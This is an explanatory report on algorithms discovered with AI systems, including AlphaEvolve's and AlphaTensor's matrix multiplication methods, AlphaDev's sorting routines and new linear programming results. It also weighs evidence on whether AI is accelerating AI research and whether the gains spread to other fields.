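A program can transform A and B in this way, multiply them with a known method, and then undo U and W. Building these steps into the weights gives a new method with the same number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues found matrices for which all the new weights are rational numbers. They did the same for AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying a 3-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-7 matrix, which uses 63 multiplications, compared with 66 for the previous best.

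The rational version with 48 multiplications works in any number system that allows division by 2. This includes real numbers, complex numbers and arithmetic modulo any odd number. It excludes arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 is zero, so this algorithm and AlphaTensor's algorithm with 47 multiplications apply to different number systems.

Dumas and colleagues also mention an earlier announcement of a similar result with 48 multiplications. In a later paper, they add that this earlier decomposition can't be rewritten without complex numbers.

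### From 4-by-4 to any size

These methods extend from small matrices to large ones through recursion. Strassen's formulas never swap the order of two factors, so they still hold if each entry is itself a matrix. A program can cut a large matrix into 4-by-4 blocks, use the 48-multiplication method on the blocks and multiply the blocks themselves in the same way. If M(n) is the number of multiplications for n-by-n matrices, then

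M(n) = 48 · M(n/4), so M(n) = n^(log₄ 48) ≈ n^2.79

| Method for 4-by-4 matrices | Multiplications | Exponent | Number systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | 3 | All |
| Strassen, applied twice | 49 | 2.81 | All |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | 2.79 | Complex numbers |
| Rational version of AlphaEvolve's method | 48 | 2.79 | Any with division by 2 |
| AlphaTensor | 47 | 2.78 | Modulo 2 |

Multiplying matrices of 4,096 rows by recursing down to single numbers takes six levels of the 48-multiplication method, which need (48/49)⁶ = 88% as many multiplications as Strassen's method. The proxy task is tiny, but exactly the same proportional saving applies at each level of recursion, so the total saving grows with matrix size.

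Recursion is also the reason why AlphaEvolve's result was new. Shmuel Winograd had already shown in 1968 how to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of plain numbers with 48 multiplications, using the identity

(a₁ + b₂) · (a₂ + b₁) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁a₂ + b₁b₂

One such product replaces two multiplications, and the program can reuse a₁a₂ along a whole row and b₁b₂ along a whole column. But the identity requires b₂a₂ to equal a₂b₂. This holds for numbers and usually fails for matrices, so Winograd's method doesn't work on blocks.

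Much lower exponents are possible in theory. In October 2026, OpenAI released a method with an exponent of 2.25 plus an arbitrarily small amount, and its proof was formalized in the proof checker Lean (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *Open No More*). In November, OpenAI proved that no method can do better if it uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Any such method needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*). But the exponent only describes how the number of operations grows with matrix size, not how large the matrices must be before a method saves time.

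### Why libraries still use the ordinary method

Every saved multiplication requires extra additions. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) gives a version of the 48-multiplication method whose operation count works out to 284 block additions and scalings per level. Two levels of Winograd's variant of Strassen's method need the equivalent of 165. The newer method saves one block multiplication out of 49 but adds 119 block additions and scalings.

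Multiplying two m × m blocks takes about 2m³ arithmetic operations, and adding them takes m². The newer method uses fewer operations when 2m³ is larger than 119m². This happens when m is above about 60, which means the whole matrix has more than about 240 rows.

Moving data also takes time. An addition reads two numbers and writes one, and in that time a chip like the Nvidia A100 can do roughly 1,000 multiplications and additions on 16-bit numbers. If every block addition goes through main memory, m has to exceed about 60,000, so the matrix needs about 240,000 rows. Such a matrix takes up 115 gigabytes, more than an A100 can hold.

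Under the same assumption, one level of Strassen's method is faster than the ordinary method only for matrices with more than about 15,000 rows. Careful code can lower these thresholds by combining additions with other steps and moving less data. Still, the thresholds help explain why libraries use the ordinary method by default. They may also explain why AlphaEvolve's practical gain in matrix multiplication at Google came from its rule for choosing tiles, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged.

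Rounding is another obstacle, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic while computers round after each step. Methods that subtract large intermediate values can magnify the errors. Dumas and colleagues compare upper bounds on this error, which grow as a power of the matrix size n. If the bound uses the largest entry of each input matrix, the exponent is 3.59 for Strassen's method, 4.09 for the first rational version with 48 multiplications and 3.61 for their new version. If it uses the root of the sum of squared entries, the exponents are 2.77, 2.63 and 2.34, in the same order, so the new version has the best guarantee by this second measure.

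Random changes to U, V and W produced the more accurate version. In tests on random matrices, it was more accurate than earlier fast methods, though it needs somewhat more additions than the first rational version. All these versions are equally correct in exact arithmetic, so the proof can't help a user choose among them.

### AlphaTensor's hardware-tuned variants

The AlphaTensor team also searched for methods that run fast on a particular chip. They rewarded the system for short running times when multiplying matrices with 8,192 rows on an Nvidia V100 GPU or a Google TPU. DeepMind reported that the resulting methods multiplied large matrices 10% to 20% faster than commonly used ones on the same hardware. The new methods also beat Strassen's method applied twice.

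For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor had no 4-by-4 method with fewer than the 49 multiplications Strassen's method uses, so its speed advantage must have come from how the additions were arranged and how well the compiler and chip handled them. That advantage was less portable than the methods' correctness, which doesn't depend on the chip. The variants also sped up multiplication of matrices larger than those in the search, but each did less well on the other chip than on the one it was optimized for.

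The V100 dates from 2017. Later GPUs can do much more arithmetic in the time it takes to move a number. The extra additions therefore take relatively more time on them, and the gains may be smaller.

### AlphaDev's sorting routines

AlphaDev, which DeepMind published in 2023, searched for short sorting programs by building them one processor instruction at a time. It was rewarded for correct output and for either short code or low running time. Its program for sorting three items has 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the human benchmark, and its program for five items has 42 instead of 46. Its program for four items tied the benchmark at 28.

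Once the three-item program has put B and C in order, so that B ≤ C, the smallest of the three items is min(A, B). The program therefore saves a step by computing min(A, B) instead of min(A, B, C).

These programs only compare and move numbers, so a finite check can again prove them correct. Three numbers can have 13 relative orders, counting ties, and five numbers can have 541. A program that correctly sorts one example of each order will sort every input of that length, however large the numbers are.

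The speed gain is less general. DeepMind's engineers translated the routines into C++ and timed them on Intel, AMD and ARM processors using several number types. They reported improvements of up to 70% for sequences of five items and about 1.7% for those of more than 250,000. A long sort calls the short routines many times, but it spends most of its time on other steps.

Part of the gain came from avoiding branches, points where the processor has to predict which instruction comes next and loses time when it is wrong. If the data are already nearly in order, its predictions are usually correct, so the gain should be smaller.

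AlphaDev's sorting routines were already part of libc++, the C++ standard library of the LLVM compiler project, when DeepMind announced the system. This was the first change to the library's short sorting routines in over a decade. The library uses the new code to sort built-in number types in their usual order, and its older routines to sort other kinds of data. The C++ standard library that comes with the GCC compiler did not get this change.

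The engineers translated AlphaDev's programs into C++. For sorting five items, they chose a version with 43 instructions over the shortest one because it translated better. The compiler turns the C++ back into processor instructions, so the exact sequence that runs can vary with the compiler and the chip.

Moderate and uneven gains were enough for the sorting routines to be adopted. The routines needed no new hardware or extra memory, and programs that use libc++ get them without changes to their own code.

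### One construction or a program for every size

AlphaEvolve's mathematical results also differ in how much their proofs cover. Novikov and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems, and it matched the best known construction in about 75% and found a better one in about 20%. Many of these results are single objects, such as an arrangement of spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. A computer can verify this arrangement, but the result does not provide one for 12 dimensions.

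Georgiev and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve's search mode, which looks for single objects of this kind. Each candidate program has a fixed time limit, for example 100 seconds, and can start from the best object found so far. Programs that helped early, when large improvements were available, may therefore be useless later. The final object may come from a chain of several specialized programs.

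In one test problem, the autocorrelation inequality, the goal is to find how low the peak of a curve can be when the curve is made by combining a function with itself. Any single function gives a valid bound, which a computer can calculate. The bound holds whether or not the program that found the function would work on anything else. Runs with a low-cost language model beat the best published bound for a few dollars in model fees.

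The finite-field Kakeya problem is the clearest success of generalizer mode, where the program has to work for every size. The aim is to build a Kakeya set, which contains a line in every direction, from as few points as possible. The points lie on a finite grid whose coordinates come from a finite number system, and the problem can be posed for larger and larger systems.

AlphaEvolve found a general construction that scored well on the sizes tested. Like a good held-out test result, this alone didn't rule out the program failing at a larger size. Google's reasoning system Deep Think then proved the construction correct and derived a formula for the number of points. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean.

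Generalization was harder in the related Nikodym problem. For each point in the grid, a Nikodym set must contain a line through that point, except possibly the point itself. The low-cost language model had been good enough for the autocorrelation problem, but it failed to find the most elaborate constructions here. AlphaEvolve's best general construction inspired a separate paper by Terence Tao, one of the co-authors.

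Georgiev and colleagues report several other problems on which AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known result. It did best where small changes to a candidate produce small changes in its score. Requiring a program to work at every size can make such gradual progress harder, because one change may help at some sizes and break the program at others.

### Linear programming

Linear programming means choosing d numbers x₁, …, x_d to make a weighted sum as large as possible while obeying n linear limits:

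maximize c · x subject to Ax ≤ b

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm, produced by an AI model, that solves every linear program in strongly polynomial time. This answered the ninth problem on the mathematician Stephen Smale's list of open problems. Companies use linear programming for scheduling and logistics, among other things. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the key claims in the algorithm's paper are formalized in Lean. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the model used or how much people guided it.

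Earlier methods had a weaker guarantee. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, the number of arithmetic operations has been bounded by a polynomial in n, d and L, where L is the number of bits needed to write down A, b and c. This bound is much larger when the numbers in a problem have 300 digits instead of 3.

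In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit on the number of operations depends only on n and d, not on the length of the numbers, though each operation still takes longer with longer numbers. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (2024) had given such an algorithm only for problems in which every row of A, or every column, has at most two nonzero entries.

The guarantee covers the worst case for every size, but it may make little difference in practice. Most real problems use numbers with few digits, so L rarely slows them down. A polynomial running time can also be enormous. Recht (2026) points out in *Galactus the Devourer* that an algorithm whose running time grows as n¹⁰⁰⁰ still counts as polynomial.

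Recht gives the extreme example of an algorithm for satisfiability that OpenAI released in October 2026. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The algorithm's running time eventually grows more slowly than that of any exponential method, but for formulas with fewer than about 10^(10²⁵) variables, it tries every combination of values. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) predict that no version of it will ever beat the method that practical solvers use.

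In linear programming, the method with the better guarantee on running time was not the faster one in practice. The ellipsoid method has had a polynomial guarantee since 1979 but was too slow to replace the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow. The simplex method usually runs fast, although it can take exponentially many steps on specially built problems. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained part of this in 2001 by proving that a little randomness is enough to keep the simplex method's running time polynomial, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025).

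*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists the new algorithm alongside a second OpenAI result from the same day. The second result shows that in some high-dimensional shapes, even the shortest path between two corners has more steps than any polynomial allows, so a simplex method that visits only exact corners can't always finish in polynomial time.

Huiberts expects this second result to have little practical effect. The smallest shape in the proof has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, and real simplex programs don't follow exact corners because they slightly change the limits or costs as they run. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a simplex method that changes the limits in this way runs in polynomial time.

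As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published timings of the new linear programming algorithm against existing solvers, so its practical speed is unknown. That speed can't be determined from the proof. Someone would have to write an efficient implementation and compare it with well-tuned solvers on real scheduling and logistics problems.

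## Does the search method carry over where its products do not?

According to Google DeepMind and its customers, AlphaEvolve has produced gains in DNA sequencing, power grids and other fields where the kernels and packing rules it discovered would be useless. Each new field still needs experts who can write a program that scores candidate solutions. It is much less certain that faster AI research speeds up work that no program can score.

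### Two routes into other fields

People in another field can reuse what an automated research loop discovered, or they can run the search again on a problem of their own.

An improvement is most widely useful when many other things depend on the part it improves. A general model learns translation, programming and chemistry in one training run, so a better optimizer reduces the compute needed for all of these skills. A faster kernel frees compute for more training, though it doesn't change what the model learns. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing tiles cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and so helped a little with everything Gemini can do. By contrast, FunSearch's packing rules are useful only for packing, and even there they lose their advantage when the item sizes change.

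AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's data centers falls between these cases. The rule may not help other companies much, but it frees computing capacity that Google can use for anything, including training models.

An improvement that helps every ability may help some more than others. At equal compute, for example, Primer beat an ordinary Transformer on only a few language tasks.

If the search is rerun in each new setting, its discoveries don't have to transfer. Meta already does this when it searches for new kernels on each chip. Karpathy's autoresearch loop could work on other programs if someone replaced its validation loss with a suitable score.

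### AlphaEvolve outside AI research

In May 2026, a year after announcing AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues described how Google and outside companies had used it since. The table lists the main results outside AI research.

| Field | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Genomics | Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Power grids | Predicting workable settings for a grid | Feasible solutions up from 14% to over 88% |
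| Natural disasters | Predicting risk in 20 categories, such as floods | Accuracy up 5% overall |
| Quantum computing | Designing circuits for simulating molecules | A tenth of the error of earlier optimized circuits |
| Databases (Google's Spanner) | Deciding when to merge stored data | 20% less write amplification |
| Payments (Klarna) | Training a large Transformer | Twice the speed, with better quality |
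| Logistics (FM Logistic) | Planning routes | 10.4% more efficient |
| Advertising (WPP) | Modeling campaign data | Accuracy 10% above that of manually optimized models |
| Molecular simulation (Schrödinger) | Training and running models of the forces between atoms | About 4 times as fast |

Write amplification is the amount of data a database writes to storage divided by the amount users asked it to write. In the power grid task, a neural network proposes settings that should meet demand at low cost without breaking physical limits. The share of proposals that break a limit, and so need substantial further processing, fell from 86% to under 12%.

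FM Logistic's project may be small despite the 10.4% improvement. Its new routes save just over 15,000 kilometers a year. If the 10.4% refers to distance, the old routes totaled about 144,000 kilometers a year, roughly what one or two long-haul trucks drive.

All these figures come from Google DeepMind and its customers, who have an interest in publicizing successes. They don't describe how they tested most of the results, so outsiders can't judge how strong the baselines were or whether the gains hold on data the search never used. They also don't say how many projects failed.

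In six of the nine rows, AlphaEvolve improved a machine learning model or its training. Much of its reported spread to other fields is therefore to the machine learning used in those fields, which is close to what the system already did well. The routing, database and quantum computing results are better evidence that the method works on other kinds of problems.

### What experts must supply

Encryption gives a detailed example of what a new field has to provide. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, but it needs 100 to 100,000 times as much computation and memory as working on the plain data. Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, used AlphaEvolve to speed up two encryption schemes. One, TFHE, encrypts bits or short whole numbers, and the other, CKKS, encrypts lists of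 real or complex numbers. The researchers had to prepare four things:

- **A starting program.** They used well-optimized code from two existing libraries and chose which functions AlphaEvolve could change. With too little code to change, the search would have little to improve. With too much, it might weaken the encryption.
- **A scoring program.** It ran each candidate on a real TPU and gave higher scores for shorter running times. Gorantala and colleagues recommend timing a whole module, because data movement can cancel out the speedup of a single step.
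- **Correctness and security tests.** For TFHE, the tests encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate, decrypted the output and compared it with the right answer. For CKKS, they compared outputs with a hidden set of expected results. Other checks made sure that any change to the encryption settings kept the required level of security.
- **Prompts.** These described the encryption method and the chip, and suggested optimizations to try.

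The search used 100 TPU v5e chips and found its improvements within 24 hours. For TFHE, it cut the time of the main operation from 10 to 4 milliseconds, a 2.5x speedup. For CKKS, it sped up one operation by 1.31x and another by 1.18x. The baselines were code experts had already tuned for TPUs.

Nearly half of the TFHE saving came from deleting a step that converted some values to 8-bit integers before multiplying them. AlphaEvolve left them in bf16, a 16-bit format, which was safe because they ranged only from 0 to 255 and bf16 represents every whole number up to 256 exactly. With larger values, the same edit could give wrong answers. Few other programs could reuse this edit, but other teams could use the same search procedure on their own code.

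A person still has to review the winning program before merging it into the library. Gorantala and colleagues say a program could in principle check whether the old and new code are equivalent, but nobody has yet solved that problem.

Encryption suits this method because a computer can quickly check each answer and time each candidate. In drug development, the result that matters comes from patients and may take years, so a search would have to rely on a proxy, such as a laboratory test or a simulation.

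### Davis's criticisms

A search method doesn't always carry over, even to neighboring problems. According to Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, DeepMind had conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end because its developers could not extend it beyond matrix multiplication. Davis, writing a few weeks after AlphaEvolve was announced, was impressed by its practical gains at Google and by the range of problems it was applied to, compared with the four that DeepMind first tried with FunSearch.

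Davis's main criticism is that AlphaEvolve handles a remarkably narrow range of problems, even within mathematics, and that there was no evidence it would help other sciences. The applications reported in 2026 weaken the claim about other sciences. They don't refute the claim about narrowness, since they too seem to be problems where a program can score each candidate.

Davis also notes that users can adjust many settings, including the content of the prompts and the order of the tests. Finding good values may take a lot of experience and experimentation, so it was unclear how well AlphaEvolve would work with its default settings. This matters for the second route because a company in another field has to set up the system for a problem that the system's developers may know little about.

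The last criticism is that DeepMind had described the 13 mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve beat the best known result, but not the more than 37 on which it didn't. It also hadn't published how much human time, how many attempts or how much computing each result took. Georgiev and colleagues later described several mathematical failures, which partly answers the criticism, but it still applies to the commercial uses. Nobody can estimate a new user's chance of success without knowing the number of failures, or tell how much of a gain to credit to the search without knowing how much human effort went into it.

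### Training a model to search

In the examples so far, the language model started each search without any experience from earlier ones. In *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn to search better in general. They ran a large language model in OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on 371 tasks, including programming contests, mathematical constructions, GPU kernels and equations for physical systems. The runs produced about 156,000 records, each containing a program, the program it was turned into, and the change in score.

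They then trained four smaller models, with 2 to 9 billion weights each, to imitate the edits that had raised the score on 355 of the tasks. They tested the models inside OpenEvolve on 22 held-out tasks and compared them with the same models before this training.

Lee and colleagues report an average gain of 10.22% over the original models. But their main table shows a gain of that size only for the largest model:

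| Model | Average gain |
|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 1.56% |
| 4 billion weights | 3.40% |
| 8 billion weights | 3.17% |
| 9 billion weights | 10.24% |

These averages cover only ten of the tasks. For the largest model, most of the average gain comes from one task, packing 26 circles into a square. Its score on that task rose by 65%, from 1.17 to 1.94, while the best human result is 2.63. The original model had done unusually badly, since an untrained model less than half its size scored 1.68. Without this task, the average gain would be about 4%. The median gain over all ten tasks is about 2%.

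Lee and colleagues separately scored six programming contest problems, and the results give stronger support. The largest model's average score rose from 32 to 46 out of 100, and the 4-billion-weight model's rose from 15 to 32. The 8-billion-weight model hardly improved.

Some of the held-out tasks also resemble the training tasks. Five of the six contest problems came from a newer version of the benchmark that had supplied 172 of the training tasks. Lee and colleagues treat them as independent because such problems often differ in their goals and solutions. Even so, the experiment tests transfer to new problems of familiar kinds more than transfer to a new field.

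Training on a wider variety of tasks helped, as it did for learned reinforcement learning rules. Increasing the number of training tasks from 15 to 355 raised scores on held-out tasks by an average of 14.1%. All the training and most of the testing used OpenEvolve, so the models may have learned some strategies that work well only with OpenEvolve. Every task also came with a scoring program, so the experiment doesn't show whether the skill would help on tasks without one.

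### Three assessments of AI companies

If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting models may also speed up work in other fields. The first step in that argument is to measure how much faster AI research has become, and three assessments from late 2026 differ on this.

The highest estimate is for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

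The main public evidence for this estimate is an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

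Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic's secrecy also limits the first route, because other companies can't reuse a discovery that Anthropic doesn't publish. The discovery's effects can still reach other fields through Claude.

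OpenAI measured how often its agents finish research tasks without help, and the results varied widely. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for complex code that runs finished models. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46%. It had been 23% in March, according to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

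Higher success rates on tasks don't translate directly into faster progress. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that overall progress will probably not keep pace with the company's measures of activity, such as code written and experiments run, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

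In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, says AI had automated some parts of the company's AI research but people remained involved. In late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build their successors) as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October and November statements may be compatible, since AI can contribute a lot to a project without making it much faster overall. The company's situation may also have changed in the weeks between them.

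The assessments differ in company, date and measure, so they don't directly contradict one another. METR measured how fast models improve, OpenAI measured how often agents finish a task, and Google measured whether the whole research process had sped up. None of the three measured progress in any other field.

### The case for wide spillover

The best argument for wide spillover is that the two routes reinforce each other. A language model writes the edits in AlphaEvolve and similar systems, so a better general model should also improve the search in every field that has a scoring program. There is some evidence for this in the NanoGPT speedrun, where two newer models made real progress and two older ones did not. A biologist with a good scoring program could then get better results by switching to a newer model.

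This effect would be large if AI research keeps accelerating. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A system far better than people at nearly everything could presumably write its own scoring programs and do work that has no scoring program.

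That conclusion depends on the acceleration continuing to compound, and there is little public evidence that it will. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusions but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that matters most here.

### The case for limited spillover

The main reason to expect limited spillover is that AI improves most easily where a computer can check the answers. This applies to training as well as search, because reinforcement learning needs a reward. METR's estimate for Anthropic also mostly covers such tasks, so it doesn't show that models are improving twice as fast at everything else.

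METR's next study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested the difference more directly by giving public models some tasks that call for judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Choosing a research direction requires similar judgment, and it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

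These results are the best evidence for limited spillover, but they measure how good the models are now, not how fast they are improving. Models that do poorly on two kinds of task could still be improving quickly. In OpenAI's figures, success also varies between research tasks, but average success on the longer tasks doubled in about seven months.

Slow physical steps would limit the gains even if models had excellent judgment. Suppose that computation takes 20% of the time in a drug discovery project, and laboratory work and trials take the rest. If a search makes the computation 4 times as fast, as Schrödinger reports for its models, the formula from the second section gives

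1 / (0.8 + 0.2/4) ≈ 1.18

The whole project would run about 18% faster. Even instant computation would raise the speedup only to 25%, unless better predictions also let the company skip some experiments.
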